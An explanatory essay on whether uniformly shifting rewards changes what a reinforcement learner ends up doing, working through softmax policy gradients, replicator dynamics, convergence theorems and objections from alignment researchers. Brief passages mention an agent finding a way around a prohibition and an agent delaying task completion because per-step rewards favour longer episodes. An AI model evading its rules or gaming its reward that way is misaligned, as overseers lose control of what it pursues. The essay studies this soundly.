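# If an agent reinforces everything but one thing slightly more, does that one thing take over?

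## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its choices. The agent tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more or less likely to choose that action again. Psychologists use similar models for people and animals, who learn from food, money, praise and pain. We usually divide such consequences into rewards and punishments, but the mathematics represents both with a single number, and it is not obvious that anything important changes when that number crosses zero. A good way to test this is to imagine an agent that finds everything at least a little rewarding, so that it grows more inclined towards whatever it tries, and ask whether it can still come to prefer one thing.

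The puzzle in this form comes from an exchange on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In a note on his page there, *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered two ways of thinking about goals. If a goal is a reward function or a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, then the difference between positive and negative motivation means little, because it depends on how one normalises the numbers. If a goal is instead a model of the world, as in predictive processing, a theory on which brains work by predicting what they will sense and do, then the difference is sharp, because some models are of things to move towards and others are of things to move away from. Ngo took this as a reason to give the difference more weight than he had before.

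Ngo describes the second picture at greater length in *On Goal-Models* (2026). A goal-model represents how an agent wants the world to be, much as a world-model represents how the agent thinks the world is. This makes it possible to talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, and about moving towards the goal. Ngo holds that neither idea makes sense for a reward or utility function. He calls the proposal "fairly inchoate" because he does not know exactly what a world-model is.

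A commenter under the original note replied that none of this requires world-models, because an agent can also move towards or away from rewards. The commenter argued that if the agent moves towards everything, but towards X even more, then in the long run it will do more of X on net, because it has a limited amount of probability to divide among its actions. Ngo uses "towards" to describe closing a distance between the world and a goal, while the commenter uses it to mean becoming more likely to choose an action. Whether the commenter's argument works depends on how those likelihoods change.

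### One agent, three actions

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions, X, Y and Z. Its policy is its current set of probabilities for choosing each action. An action's share is its probability under the policy, and the three shares sum to one.

Many learning agents do not adjust their shares directly. They keep a score for each action, which can be any number at all, positive or negative, and compute the shares from the scores. Niekum and Stone, in *Gradient Bandits*, a set of university course slides, call these scores preferences; people who work on neural networks usually call them logits. The usual rule for turning scores into shares is the softmax, which makes each share proportional to the exponential of its score:

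share of X = exp(score of X) / [exp(score of X) + exp(score of Y) + exp(score of Z)]

If the scores are 0 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z, their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and their shares are 9.0%, 66.5% and 24.5%. Raising every score by 1 multiplies each exponential by about 2.72. This factor cancels, so the shares don't change. Adding any other number to every score also leaves them unchanged. The shares depend only on the differences between scores. The ratio of X's share to Y's is the exponential of the difference, X's score minus Y's.

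So an agent can become "more inclined" towards all three actions, meaning that all three scores go up, without changing what it does. Its behaviour does change if one score goes up by more than the rest. Here is what happens to the same agent when X gains 2 per round while Y and Z each gain 1.

| Rounds | Scores (X, Y, Z) | Share of X | Share of Y | Share of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% |
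| 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 4, 4, 3 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6, 5, 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 10, 7, 6 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 14, 9, 8 | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Y's share falls from two thirds to less than one per cent over these seven rounds even though its score more than quadruples, which illustrates the commenter's point.

### What a learner does on each try

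The table simplifies by raising all three scores in every round, whereas a real agent tries one action at a time and learns from that one. Reinforcement is the change in scores that follows a try, scaled by the reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of someone who walks to a nearby pizza shop, pays, eats and enjoys the meal. The thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", get some of the credit and become more likely to occur next time. In this account, the agent need not want the reward or think about it. The reward determines how much the learning process strengthens whatever came just before it.

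A policy gradient is a particular rule for doing the stamping. It moves the scores in the direction that raises expected reward, which it estimates from the actions the agent has sampled. With softmax shares the rule for a single try is short. The score of the tried action changes by

step size × reward × (1 − its share)

and the score of every other action changes by

−(step size) × reward × (that other action's share).

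Suppose all three actions start with a share of one third, the step size is 0.1, and the rewards are 3 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z. If the agent tries X, the score of X goes up by 0.2, the other two scores go down by 0.1 each, and the share of X rises from 33.3% to 40.3%. If it tries Y instead, the share of Y rises to 37.9%, and if it tries Z, the share of Z rises to 35.6%. Each action gains share when tried, and X gains the most. But under this rule the changes in the scores on each try sum to zero, so the other actions lose whatever score the tried action gains. "It reinforces everything" therefore means that the agent reinforces whichever action it tries, and cannot mean that all the shares go up together.

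An action's gap is the best action's average reward minus its own. Here the gap is 1 for Y and 2 for Z. The zero point is the reward level above which a try strengthens an action and below which it weakens it. For the agent just described, it is 0. A shift, written k, is a constant added to every reward. With k = −4, the rewards become −1, −2 and −3. The gaps are the same as before, but each try now makes the tried action less likely instead of more likely, and this effect is weakest for X. Trying X cuts its share from 33.3% to 31.1%, while trying Z cuts its share from 33.3% to 27.0%.

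The learner can also move the zero point itself by subtracting a reference value, called the baseline, from each reward before using it. With the original rewards and a baseline of 2, trying X strengthens X, trying Y changes nothing, and trying Z weakens Z. So the same reward of 1 for choosing Z can strengthen or weaken Z, depending on a baseline that has nothing to do with Z. In their slides, Niekum and Stone compare a choice between rewards of 98 and 100 with a choice between −1 and 1. The gap is 2 in both cases, and a baseline of 99 turns the first into the second. With 98 and 100, a single try gives the learner a large push towards whichever action it took. With −1 and 1, it gives a small push towards the better action or away from the worse one. Niekum and Stone use this contrast to explain why a good baseline steadies learning, although a constant shift leaves the update unchanged when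 averaged over the actions the policy would pick.

How often the agent tries each action also affects how much that action is reinforced. Learning is on-policy when the agent learns from actions drawn from its current policy, and off-policy when they come from an older policy or a different one, as when it learns from a record of someone else's choices. The agent described earlier picks X 9.0% of the time, Y 66.5% and Z 24.5%, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Suppose it uses a cruder rule than the policy gradient and adds each reward to the score of the tried action. Over a thousand on-policy tries with the policy held fixed, Y would receive about 1,330 points of reinforcement and X about 270, even though X has the higher reward. If the thousand tries came instead from a policy that picks all three equally often, X would receive about 1,000 points and Y about 667.

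"Reinforces X slightly more" can therefore mean more per try or more in total, and X can get more by one measure but less by the other. The policy gradient partly corrects for how often each action is tried. Trying Y, already a favourite, gives it only about a third of the full push, while trying X gives X about nine tenths. Each rewarded try of one action also lowers the scores of the others. This correction applies to on-policy learning, because the rule assumes that the samples come from the current policy.

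### Three strengths of the claim

"It will do more of X" can mean that the agent does X more than before, that it does X more than anything else, or that it does X almost exclusively. People easily confuse these claims, but each is true under different conditions.

Doing X more than before is a weak condition, since X's score need not rise the most. If the scores of X, Y and Z again start at 0, 2 and 1, and X rises by 1 and Y by 1.1 while Z stays the same, the share of X rises from 9.0% to 9.8%, because X and Y both gain probability that Z loses. The share of Y rises from 66.5% to 80.3%, so X ends up further behind Y than it was.

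The agent does X more than anything else only when X has the highest score, which depends on where the scores began as well as how they have changed since. In the table, X gained the most in every round but still did not lead for the first two. A steady advantage eventually overcomes any head start, but one that fades may not. Suppose X gains on the other two by 1 in the first round, by a half in the second, by a quarter in the third, and so on. These gains approach a total of 2, which is exactly Y's lead over X at the start. X's share then rises in every round, through 21.2%, 30.7% and 36.3% towards 42.2%, but never passes Y's. Someone who looked only at this trend might well conclude that X was bound to win.

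"Taking over" suggests that the agent does X almost exclusively, which requires a large lead. To reach a 99% share against two equally scored rivals, X needs a score about 5.3 higher than theirs; against a thousand, it needs about 11.5. Because an exponential is never zero, no finite lead brings the share to 100%. The share approaches 100% only if X's lead over every rival grows without limit.

The commenter's argument from limited probability establishes the modest claim fairly directly, because if X gains more than everything else, its share must go up. But the commenter also says that an agent which always moves towards everything will eventually learn the right thing. This means at least that X comes out ahead, which does not follow from shares summing to one. It also requires that X's advantage last long enough and that the agent keep trying X often enough to discover that advantage.

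### Taking the question literally

The question can also be read another way, because "everything but one thing" ordinarily means everything except one thing. On that reading, the agent strengthens all its other options and either leaves that one alone or strengthens it less.

If Y and Z are reinforced and X is not, X's share falls, even if X starts ahead. With scores of 2 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z, X begins with 66.5%. If Y and Z each rise by 1 per round while X stays at 2, X's share drops to 42.2% after one round, 21.2% after two, 9.0% after three and 1.3% after five. Smaller steps have the same effect but take longer. From a start of one third each, raising Y and Z by 0.1 per round brings X down to 31.1% after one round, 15.5% after ten and 0.3% after fifty.

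No one thing takes over in this case either. Y and Z have risen by equal amounts, so the ratio between their shares stays the same, and they split the share X loses roughly 73% to 27%. Because the shares depend only on differences, raising everything except X by 1 has the same effect as lowering only X by 1.

The result is even harsher for X when the agent learns from single tries. Suppose X gives a reward of 0, while Y and Z both give positive rewards. Trying X then changes no scores, but under the policy gradient each try of Y or Z slightly lowers X's score, so a neutral outcome acts as a mild punishment when all the others are rewarded. The question here is about the reverse case, where the alternatives are all rewarded but X is rewarded slightly more.

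On one view of that case, only differences in reward matter in the long run, and whether a signal counts as reward or punishment depends on where zero is set. On a second view, a real agent in a large world never reaches the long run, because it tries only a tiny fraction of its possible actions and has to guess at the rest. On a third, reward and punishment work differently, because an agent told to keep going knows what to do next, while an agent told to stop still has to find something else to do.

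## The case that only differences in reward matter

On this view, an agent that finds everything rewarding will end up behaving like one that finds everything unpleasant, if the differences in reward between their options are the same. The commenter on Ngo's note argued that if we raise every reward a little, so that some mildly unpleasant things become mildly pleasant, the agent may learn a bit faster or slower but will converge to the same behaviour.

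This case depends on two claims. The first is that adding a constant to every reward leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, which takes a few lines to prove. The second is that an agent which keeps moving in that direction eventually chooses the best action almost every time. This is much harder to prove, and it holds under narrower conditions.

### Why the constant cancels

Take the agent with three actions that learns by policy gradient, and add k to every reward. Let p be X's share and h the step size, which many papers call the learning rate. What does k by itself do to X's score? With probability p the agent tries X, and k then raises X's score by an extra hk(1 − p). With probability 1 − p it tries something else, and k lowers X's score by an extra hkp. On average, the effect is

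p × hk(1 − p) − (1 − p) × hkp = 0

For example, if X's share is one third, h is 0.1 and k is 10, then X gains an extra 0.67 whenever the agent tries it and loses an extra 0.33 whenever the agent tries Y or Z. The losses are half as large but happen twice as often, so they cancel the gains on average. The extra gains and losses also cancel for Y and Z, and for any other shares.

The general proof does not depend on the softmax at all. The policy gradient is the slope of expected reward, meaning how much expected reward changes when we nudge the numbers that determine the policy. Expected reward is the sum of each action's share times its reward. After the shift it becomes

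Σ share × (reward + k) = Σ share × reward + k × Σ share = old expected reward + k

The shares sum to one whatever the scores are, so the added term is k times 1, and the slope of a constant is zero. *Off-Policy RL* (2025), an online tutorial, gives the same proof line by line for whole sequences of actions, with a baseline b in place of k. The key step in this proof is the commenter's point that the total probability is fixed.

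It helps to see what remains once the constant has gone. Averaged over the actions the agent might try, each action's score changes by

h × its share × (its reward − the average reward)

where the average reward weights each action by its current share. With shares of 9.0%, 66.5% and 24.5% and rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the average reward is 1.85. X is 1.15 better than that, and Z is 0.85 worse. If k is −4, X's reward becomes −1 and the average becomes −2.15, so X is still 1.15 better than average. The agent's own average has taken over the job that the zero point seemed to do.

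The constant still affects individual tries, and the variation it adds to them slows learning. It disappears completely if the agent learns the reward of every action in each round, including those it did not try. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) study this case in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* and point out that subtracting the average payoff from every action's payoff has no effect on the policy.

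In expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes. Adding k to the utility of every outcome adds k to every gamble's average, again because the probabilities within each gamble sum to one, so the ranking stays the same. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number doesn't change the ranking either. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If someone prefers tea to coffee, we can't tell from their choices between gambles whether coffee has positive or negative utility.

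This parallel supports the view that differences in reward determine which action is best. It is less helpful for predicting whether an agent will find that action, because expected-utility theory describes agents who already have their preferences and does not cover how they learn.

### How a small gap grows

To see how quickly a slight advantage builds up, drop Z and leave two actions, with X better than Y by a gap of D. X's reward exceeds the average by D times Y's share, and Y's falls short of it by D times X's share. On an average try, then, X's score rises by hDp(1 − p) and Y's falls by the same amount. Let L be X's lead, meaning X's score minus Y's, which is also the logarithm of the odds that the agent picks X. The lead grows by

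2hD × p(1 − p)

per try. It grows fastest when the shares are even. As X's share approaches 100%, p(1 − p) approaches zero and the lead grows more and more slowly. The softmax lets us write p in terms of L, which gives

dL/dt = hD / (1 + cosh L)

where t is the number of tries and cosh L is the average of exp(L) and exp(−L). For an agent that starts with even shares, the solution is

L + sinh L = hDt

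where sinh L is half the difference between exp(L) and exp(−L). These equations treat the average motion as smooth, which is a fair approximation when each step is small.

Suppose the gap and the step size are both 0.1, so hD is 0.01. A share of 99% requires a lead L of 4.6, which makes L + sinh L about 54. X therefore needs about 5,400 tries to reach that share.

The replicator equation describes a faster version of this process. It comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how different types spread through a population when some reproduce more successfully than others. In the present terms,

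rate of change of X's share = h × X's share × (X's reward − the average reward)

With two actions, this makes X's lead L grow by hD on every try. If the shares start even, L = hDt after t tries, and X now reaches 99% after only 460 tries.

| Share of X | Tries under softmax policy gradient | Tries under the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 243 | 110 |
| 90% | 664 | 220 |
| 99% | 5,409 | 460 |
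| 99.9% | 50,641 | 691 |

Population growth illustrates the replicator result. If one species grows at a continuous rate of 3% a year and another at 2%, both become more numerous every year, but the faster one goes from half the total to 99% of it in 460 years. This shift would take just as long if the rates were −1% and −2%, with both species dying out.

In both equations, D appears only in the product hDt, so if the gap is a tenth as large, X takes ten times as long to reach any given share, but it still reaches it. This is the best case for saying that "slightly more" is enough, because any advantage, however small, eventually makes X take over.

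The two rules slow down so differently because one has an extra factor. Under the replicator equation, an action's score in effect grows with its reward, however often the agent chooses it. The opening example, in which X gained 2 in every round and its rivals gained 1, worked this way. In the softmax policy gradient, as Hennes and colleagues show, the update is also multiplied by the action's own share, so an action the agent rarely chooses gains slowly even when it is the best. If X starts at 1% and hD is 0.01, it needs about 10,800 tries to reach 99% by policy gradient, against about 920 under the replicator equation.

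Hennes and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a coin-matching game in which a player wins by showing the same side as an opponent. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured how much each learner lost compared with always showing the better side. For the softmax policy gradient, this loss grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third option that always lost, it grew in proportion to the number of rounds. For Hedge, a rule that simply adds each action's reward to its score, the loss stayed nearly constant in both versions. By the time tails became the better choice, the policy-gradient learner hardly ever chose it, so the score for tails recovered slowly.

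Natural gradient ascent, a variant of the policy gradient that measures a step by how much it changes the policy, removes the extra factor. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that this variant reproduces the replicator equation exactly, whereas ordinary gradient ascent on softmax scores only resembles it. Natural gradient ascent is also faster, but it can get stuck on a worse action when it learns from single tries.

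With more than two actions, the best one may become less likely for a while under the ordinary rule. Suppose the scores of X, Y and Z are 0, 2 and 1, and the rewards are 3, 2 and −5. With a step size of 0.1, the average update raises X's score by 0.024 and Y's by 0.108, since the agent chooses Y far more often. X's probability falls from 9.0% to 8.8% and Z's from 24.5% to 20.5%, while Y's rises.

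A lemma in the same paper helps explain why X can still come back. It gives the rate of change of one divided by the exponential of an action's score, a number that gets smaller as the score rises. Subtracting one action's rate from another's cancels everything except their difference in reward and a positive factor common to both. The gap between the two actions' numbers therefore always moves in favour of the better action, even while that action's share is falling.

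### Learning that only ever strengthens

The replicator equation also describes a learner that comes very close to the one in the question. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out a rule called Cross learning, which changes the shares directly and keeps no scores. The agent tries an action and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1. The share of the tried action then rises by

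step size × u × (1 − its share)

and every other share falls in proportion to its size. As u is never negative, the agent never becomes less likely to repeat what it has just done.

Suppose X gives a reward of 0.6 and Y gives 0.5, each has a 50% share, and the step size is 0.1. Trying X raises its share to 53%, while trying Y raises Y's share to 52.5%. On average, X's share rises by a quarter of a percentage point, which is exactly the change the replicator equation gives.

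Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, made the general connection between reinforcement learning and the replicator equation. They compared a model of biological evolution with Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller's learning model, in which experience directly raises or lowers the probability of each response. As the steps become very small and very frequent, the evolutionary model turns into the replicator equation, and the learning model does too under conditions that Börgers and Sarin give. When those conditions fail, the replicator equation still describes part of the motion, but there is also an effect called probability matching. In psychology, this is the habit of choosing options in proportion to how often they are rewarded, even though always choosing the best one would bring more reward.

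This is good evidence for the commenter's basic intuition. An agent can strengthen everything it tries and, on average, respond only to how each option compares with the rest. But the result, as Garrido-Merchán states it, is that the learner comes to follow the replicator equation over any fixed, finite period as the step size goes to zero. It doesn't establish where an agent with a step size of 0.1 will be after a billion tries, and rules of this kind can get stuck on one option. We also can't shift the payoffs too far, because a payoff much above 1 could push a share above 100%.

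### From the average to a single run

An agent has only one history. It might have bad luck with X early on, settle on Y, and then try X so rarely that it never learns X is better. This can happen even if the average update favours X.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Small steps no more*, proved that the softmax policy gradient escapes this trap in the simplest setting. For any constant step size, however large, the share of the best action approaches 100% with probability 1 as the number of tries goes to infinity. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

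- The agent faces the same choice every time, with a finite number of actions. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines.
- The rewards for each action come from a distribution that never changes, and they stay within fixed limits. They can be positive or negative.
- No two actions have the same average reward.
- Each action has its own score, and the softmax turns the scores into shares.
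- The agent learns on-policy.
- The algorithm does not use a baseline.

Despite its assumption about baselines, the theorem covers an agent that subtracts a constant from every reward. Subtracting 5, for example, is a shift with k = −5, and the new rewards still have fixed limits and the same gaps. The theorem therefore applies whether an agent's rewards are all positive or all negative, which makes it much stronger support for the commenter than the cancellation of k in the average. It does not cover a baseline that changes during learning, such as a running average of recent rewards.

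The theorem assumes that no two actions have equal rewards, even two bad ones, because the proof needs to rank all the actions in strict order. Mei, Dai and colleagues suspect that the result holds without this assumption, but they leave the question open. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) summarises the theorem as requiring only that the best action be unique. If two actions tie for best, neither has a reward advantage that would make it take over from the other.

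The proof relies on the factor (1 − share) in the policy gradient. As an action's share of the probability approaches 100%, this factor approaches zero, so further rewards strengthen the action less and less. Even if the agent tried one action forever, the probability left for the others would shrink no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so enough probability always remains for the agent to eventually try another action.

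The proof starts from the assumption that the agent tries only one action, Y, infinitely often. The shares of all the other actions must then add up to a finite total over the whole run, or the agent would have tried one of them infinitely often too. Y's gains are proportional to the other actions' combined share, so Y's score can rise by only a finite amount. The other scores also stay within finite limits, so every share stays above some fixed minimum and the agent must try every action infinitely often. This contradicts the assumption, so the agent tries at least two actions infinitely often.

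With two actions, the proof is now nearly complete. X's score drifts upwards and Y's drifts downwards, and Mei, Dai and colleagues show that the accumulated drift eventually outweighs the accumulated luck. With more actions, the agent might abandon X and keep trying only Y and Z. To rule this out, they consider the worst of the actions that the agent tries infinitely often. Its reward is eventually below the agent's average, which keeps its score from rising without limit. X's score would stay finite, since the agent had stopped trying it. The agent could keep choosing the worse action without ever returning to X only if that action's lead over X became arbitrarily large, which these two facts rule out. So the agent never abandons X, and they then eliminate the remaining actions one at a time, starting from the worst.

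Mei, Dai and colleagues also ran simulations with four actions, whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. All four started with equal shares. An earlier theorem guaranteed success only for step sizes below about 0.00007. They tried step sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, running each ten times for a million steps. With step sizes of 1 and 10, every run converged on the best action. With 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best reward at the end, and with 1,000, three were.

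These failures don't contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee about any particular time. One run with a step size of 100 made almost no progress for a long period and then recovered. But someone who watched a stuck run for a million steps would reasonably think the agent had settled permanently on the wrong action.

For smaller step sizes, the simulations agree with the growth equation. When L is large, L + sinh L = hDt implies that the probability of choosing the worse action is about 1/(2hDt), so it falls to a tenth after ten times as many tries. The runs with step sizes of 1 and 10 improved at close to this rate.

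Guarantees about speed require smaller steps when the gap is small. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies a smooth approximation to the algorithm and bounds the total reward the agent loses by choosing worse actions. The bound requires a step size that shrinks with the square of the smallest gap, so a gap one tenth as large needs steps one hundredth as large. X can win with larger steps, but the agent may lose much more reward first.

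### What the proofs leave out

The shift cancels because the agent tries each action as often as its current policy says it should. Suppose instead that it learns from a record in which someone chose X a fraction q of the time, while X's share under the agent's own policy is p. The average effect of k on X's score is then

hk(q − p)

which is zero only if q equals p. If the agent chooses X half the time and the record contains it 20% of the time, a positive k lowers X's score whatever reward X brings. In general, a positive shift makes the agent imitate the record, and a negative one drives it away from the record.

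Off-policy methods can correct for this by giving more weight to actions that are rarer in the record than in the current policy. Very large weights make learning unstable, so programmers often cap them. *Off-Policy RL* shows that, once a cap takes effect, the constant no longer cancels and the push towards or away from the recorded behaviour returns. The choice of zero point for the reward then affects what the agent learns as well as how fast.

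A different problem arises when actions don't have separate scores. In a large network, many actions share the same internal features, so strengthening one action also changes others. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with four actions worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. Each action has two features, and the agent can learn only how much weight to give each feature. With one assignment of features, the agent reaches the action worth 9. When they swap the features of the actions worth 8 and 7 and keep the same starting point and step size, the agent settles on the action worth 8. From there, every gradual change in the weights that leads towards the action worth 9 first makes the agent choose worse actions more often.

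The agent used the exact average gradient, so bad luck didn't keep the best action from taking over. The zero point didn't either, since adding 100 to all four rewards would leave every step unchanged. So even when only differences in reward matter, the action with the highest reward doesn't always take over.

The commenter's proof also assumes that k is added only once per episode, to the total reward. An episode is a complete attempt at a task from start to finish. Many agents receive a reward at every step. If we add k to each of these rewards, a ten-step episode gains 10k while a two-step episode gains only 2k.

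Suppose an agent can take ten steps for a total reward of 10, or finish after two steps with a total of −2. The longer episode is better by 12. If we subtract 2 from the reward at every step, the totals become −10 and −6, and the shorter episode is now better. The totals are equal when the shift is −1.5 per step, so finishing early is better only if the shift is more negative than that. In general, a shift of k per step adds k times the gradient of the expected number of steps to the policy gradient. For a nonzero shift, this term is zero only when the policy has no influence on how long episodes last.

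If all episodes have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless, because it changes every total by the same amount. If episodes vary in length, the constant rewards or penalizes continuing. An agent that receives a little extra reward at every step has a reason to put off finishing, even if finishing is the point of the task.

Someone who holds that only differences matter can accept this example. The agent receives no more reward after an episode ends, so stopping effectively gives it zero per step. Shifting the reward for the steps it takes, but not for the steps it skips by stopping, changes the difference between continuing and stopping. If the agent also received k for each skipped step, the longer episode would total −10 and the shorter one −22, so the longer one would again be better by 12.

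## Two objections: the long run never arrives, and reward and punishment differ in kind

Nobody in the exchange under Ngo's note disputed that a constant cancels on average. One sceptic replied that this hardly matters for real agents, because none of them lives long enough to benefit. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that good and bad signals do different jobs in a brain, so moving a signal across zero changes what an animal does next, even if the differences between signals stay the same.

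### A world too large to try

The sceptic compared the commenter's result with theorems about AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Those theorems can be true without applying to any agent we could build or meet. Most proofs of convergence assume that the agent tries more or less everything and gradually learns what to prefer. A real agent experiences a tiny fraction of its world and has to guess the rest by generalising. The sceptic claimed that a shift in the average reward could break learning altogether in those conditions.

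Suppose an agent has a billion actions and a million tries, and knowing the reward of one action doesn't help predict the reward of any other. The agent can try at most 0.1% of the actions, so without a hint about where to look, its chance of ever trying the best one is at most 0.1%. If it picks at random, it needs about 690 million tries to cover half the actions and about 4.6 billion to cover 99% of them. The theorem of Mei, Dai and colleagues still applies, since a billion is finite, but the agent runs out of tries long before the theorem becomes useful.

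The zero point affects what the agent learns during those million tries. Suppose all the actions start with equal shares, the step size is 0.1, and every reward is close to 1. Nearly every try picks a new action and raises its score by about 0.1, so by the end the combined share of the tried actions has risen from 0.10% to about 0.11%. If we subtract 2 from every reward, the rewards are close to −1 and the combined share falls to about 0.09%. The first agent becomes slightly more likely to repeat actions it has tried and the second slightly less likely, although the gaps between the actions' rewards are identical. This effect of the zero point would disappear in the long run, but neither agent gets that far.

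However, in most worlds some actions are related. Suppose the billion actions are doors, half of them red and half blue, and the agent keeps only one score for each colour. Red doors are better by 0.1 on average, the step size is 0.001, and every reward includes an added constant of 1. If we hold each colour's share of the choices at one half to compare the two effects, the gap raises red's score by 25 over a million tries, while random variation from the constant typically moves it by about 0.5 in either direction. The agent has learned to prefer red doors after opening at most 0.1% of all the doors.

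So the answer depends on how many separate things the agent has to learn compared with how many tries it gets, rather than on the size of the world. Generalisation supports the commenter's view when the tries cover every kind of action, and the sceptic's when they miss some kinds entirely. For example, if the only green doors are in a wing the agent never visits, how it would treat them depends on what it carries over from red and blue ones.

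An agent might also never try everything because some actions would kill it. The AI researcher Alex Turner makes this point in *Reward is not the optimization target*, using a method called value iteration. This method keeps an estimate of how good each situation is and repeatedly updates it from the estimates for neighbouring situations. A large, distant reward first raises the estimates for the situations next to it, then for their neighbours, and eventually for the agent's own situation. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the agent would set off to get it. Turner observes that real learners don't have to do this, because they can avoid ever trying the drug, and that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

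Turner concludes that the convergence theorems don't apply to real agents "even in spirit". This claim is stronger than the one about a billion actions, because extra time can't help an agent that has destroyed itself. It rules out any guarantee that the best action will take over, but it doesn't yet show that the zero point matters, because an agent could fail to find the best action wherever we put zero.

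### What the agent strengthened along the way

Turner's argument about the zero point appears in the discussion of another of his posts, *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*. The post describes how a baby might come to value juice. It first learns to drink juice that is in front of it. Later, it learns to turn towards juice nearby, which puts the juice in front of it and triggers the first habit. Then it learns to cross the room to the juice. Each new habit leads to a situation in which the older ones work, so they are rewarded together and the baby's interest in juice becomes more sophisticated.

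Turner thinks a rule against killing doesn't grow like this. When the rule works, the agent refrains from killing someone, and nothing then happens that would teach it to apply the rule earlier or more cleverly. The rule stays simple, and the agent may find a way around it while pursuing its other goals. He therefore suggests training an AI to protect and help people, not only to avoid killing them. He presents this as a guess based on intuition.

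One commenter there raised the familiar objection that the zero point shouldn't affect the choice between two actions if the difference between their rewards stays fixed. Turner answered that this is true only of optimal policies, which already get as much reward as possible. In a learned policy, a positive reward strengthens and generalises habits such as approaching juice, while a negative reward weakens them. Two agents could then generalise differently because they strengthened different habits while learning.

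An agent chooses between juice and water, starting with a 50% share for each and a step size of 0.1. All kinds of juice have a single score. The agent happens to try apple juice first, for a reward of 3, and then orange juice, for a reward of 2. Under the policy gradient, its share for juice rises from 50% to 61.5%. If every reward is 4 lower, the same two drinks bring −1 and −2, and the share for juice falls from 50% to 42.3%. Apple juice earns 1 more than orange juice in both cases, but the agent with the higher rewards is more likely to accept grape juice if someone offers it next.

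The second agent will learn to prefer juice if it faces this choice repeatedly. If water is worth 0 before the shift, it is worth −4 afterwards, so each glass of water pushes the agent back towards juice harder than the juice pushed it away. The average update favours juice in both cases. The difference can last if the agent's early habits determine which situations it meets later. For example, an agent that has learned to stay out of the kitchen will get few more chances to compare the drinks. The theorem about the softmax policy gradient doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the agent always faces the same choice.

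Another commenter, tailcalled, doubted that the sign of the reward explains Turner's contrast between juice and killing. On this account, a habit grows when the agent's choices make a difference to its reward. An agent near some juice is rewarded if it walks over to the juice but not if it stays put. Most agents can easily avoid killing anyone, so their choices make no difference to whether a killing happens. But a positive value can also fail to grow for this reason. Someone who always carries a juice dispenser has nothing to learn about finding juice, and neither does someone in a desert with no juice.

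This objection is good because there is no gap between the available actions in any of these cases, so the view that only differences matter predicts that nothing will grow. That view also implies that a prohibition should become more sophisticated where it is easy to break by accident. Turner accepted that a rule against killing might develop further in a world where accidental killing is easy, but he still felt there was some important difference he couldn't quite articulate.

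The commenter who raised the difficulty about zero also found a case where the sign of a reward matters even for an optimal policy. Suppose an agent can enter a room and choose between rewards of 2 and 1, or stay outside and get 0. It goes in and takes the 2. If we subtract 3 from the rewards in the room, they become −1 and −2, and the agent stays outside, although it still prefers the first reward in the room to the second. As with episodes of different lengths, the shift doesn't apply equally to every option, because it lowers the rewards for entering but not the reward for staying outside.

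Under Ngo's note, the original commenter gave two replies to the large-world objection. The first was that the problem is formal enough for anyone to implement the algorithm and see whether the result matters for an agent with limited computing power. In the second, the commenter agreed that an agent that found everything extremely blissful would never learn anything in practice, but still held that a small shift affects only the speed of learning. People still learn as their moods drift up and down, which the commenter took as a sign that small shifts do little harm.

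The offer to run the algorithm is fair, but the result will depend on the environment we run it in. A simulation with four actions can't test a claim about agents that never try most of their possible actions. Language models make better subjects, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^94 passages of twenty pieces each, and the models have to generalise among them. The reply about small shifts is harder to assess, because whether a shift is small depends on the size of the gaps. If the gaps are around 0.001, a change from mildly unpleasant to mildly pleasant is far larger than the gaps.

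### Keep going, or try something else

Many bacteria find food by a method called run-and-tumble. The bacterium swims in a straight line (the run), then stops and turns to face a random direction (the tumble). It keeps running if conditions are improving and tumbles if they are getting worse, so it doesn't have to know where the food is.

Byrnes thinks our minds do something similar with thoughts. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he uses "valence" for a brain signal that determines whether the current thought stays or goes. Suppose you think of opening the window. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and you may get up and do it. If it is negative, the brain discards the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. He guesses that this signal evolved from one that controlled movement in our worm-like ancestors about 600 million years ago.

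Negative valence in this sense need not be unpleasant. Byrnes gives the example of someone who is working on an equation, considers subtracting 3 from both sides, sees that it won't help and drops the idea. The thought had negative valence but wasn't unpleasant. An unpleasant action can also have positive valence, as when you climb the stairs to fetch a sweater because you are cold. So he is distinguishing between continuing a thought or action and replacing it, which is not quite the distinction between pleasure and pain.

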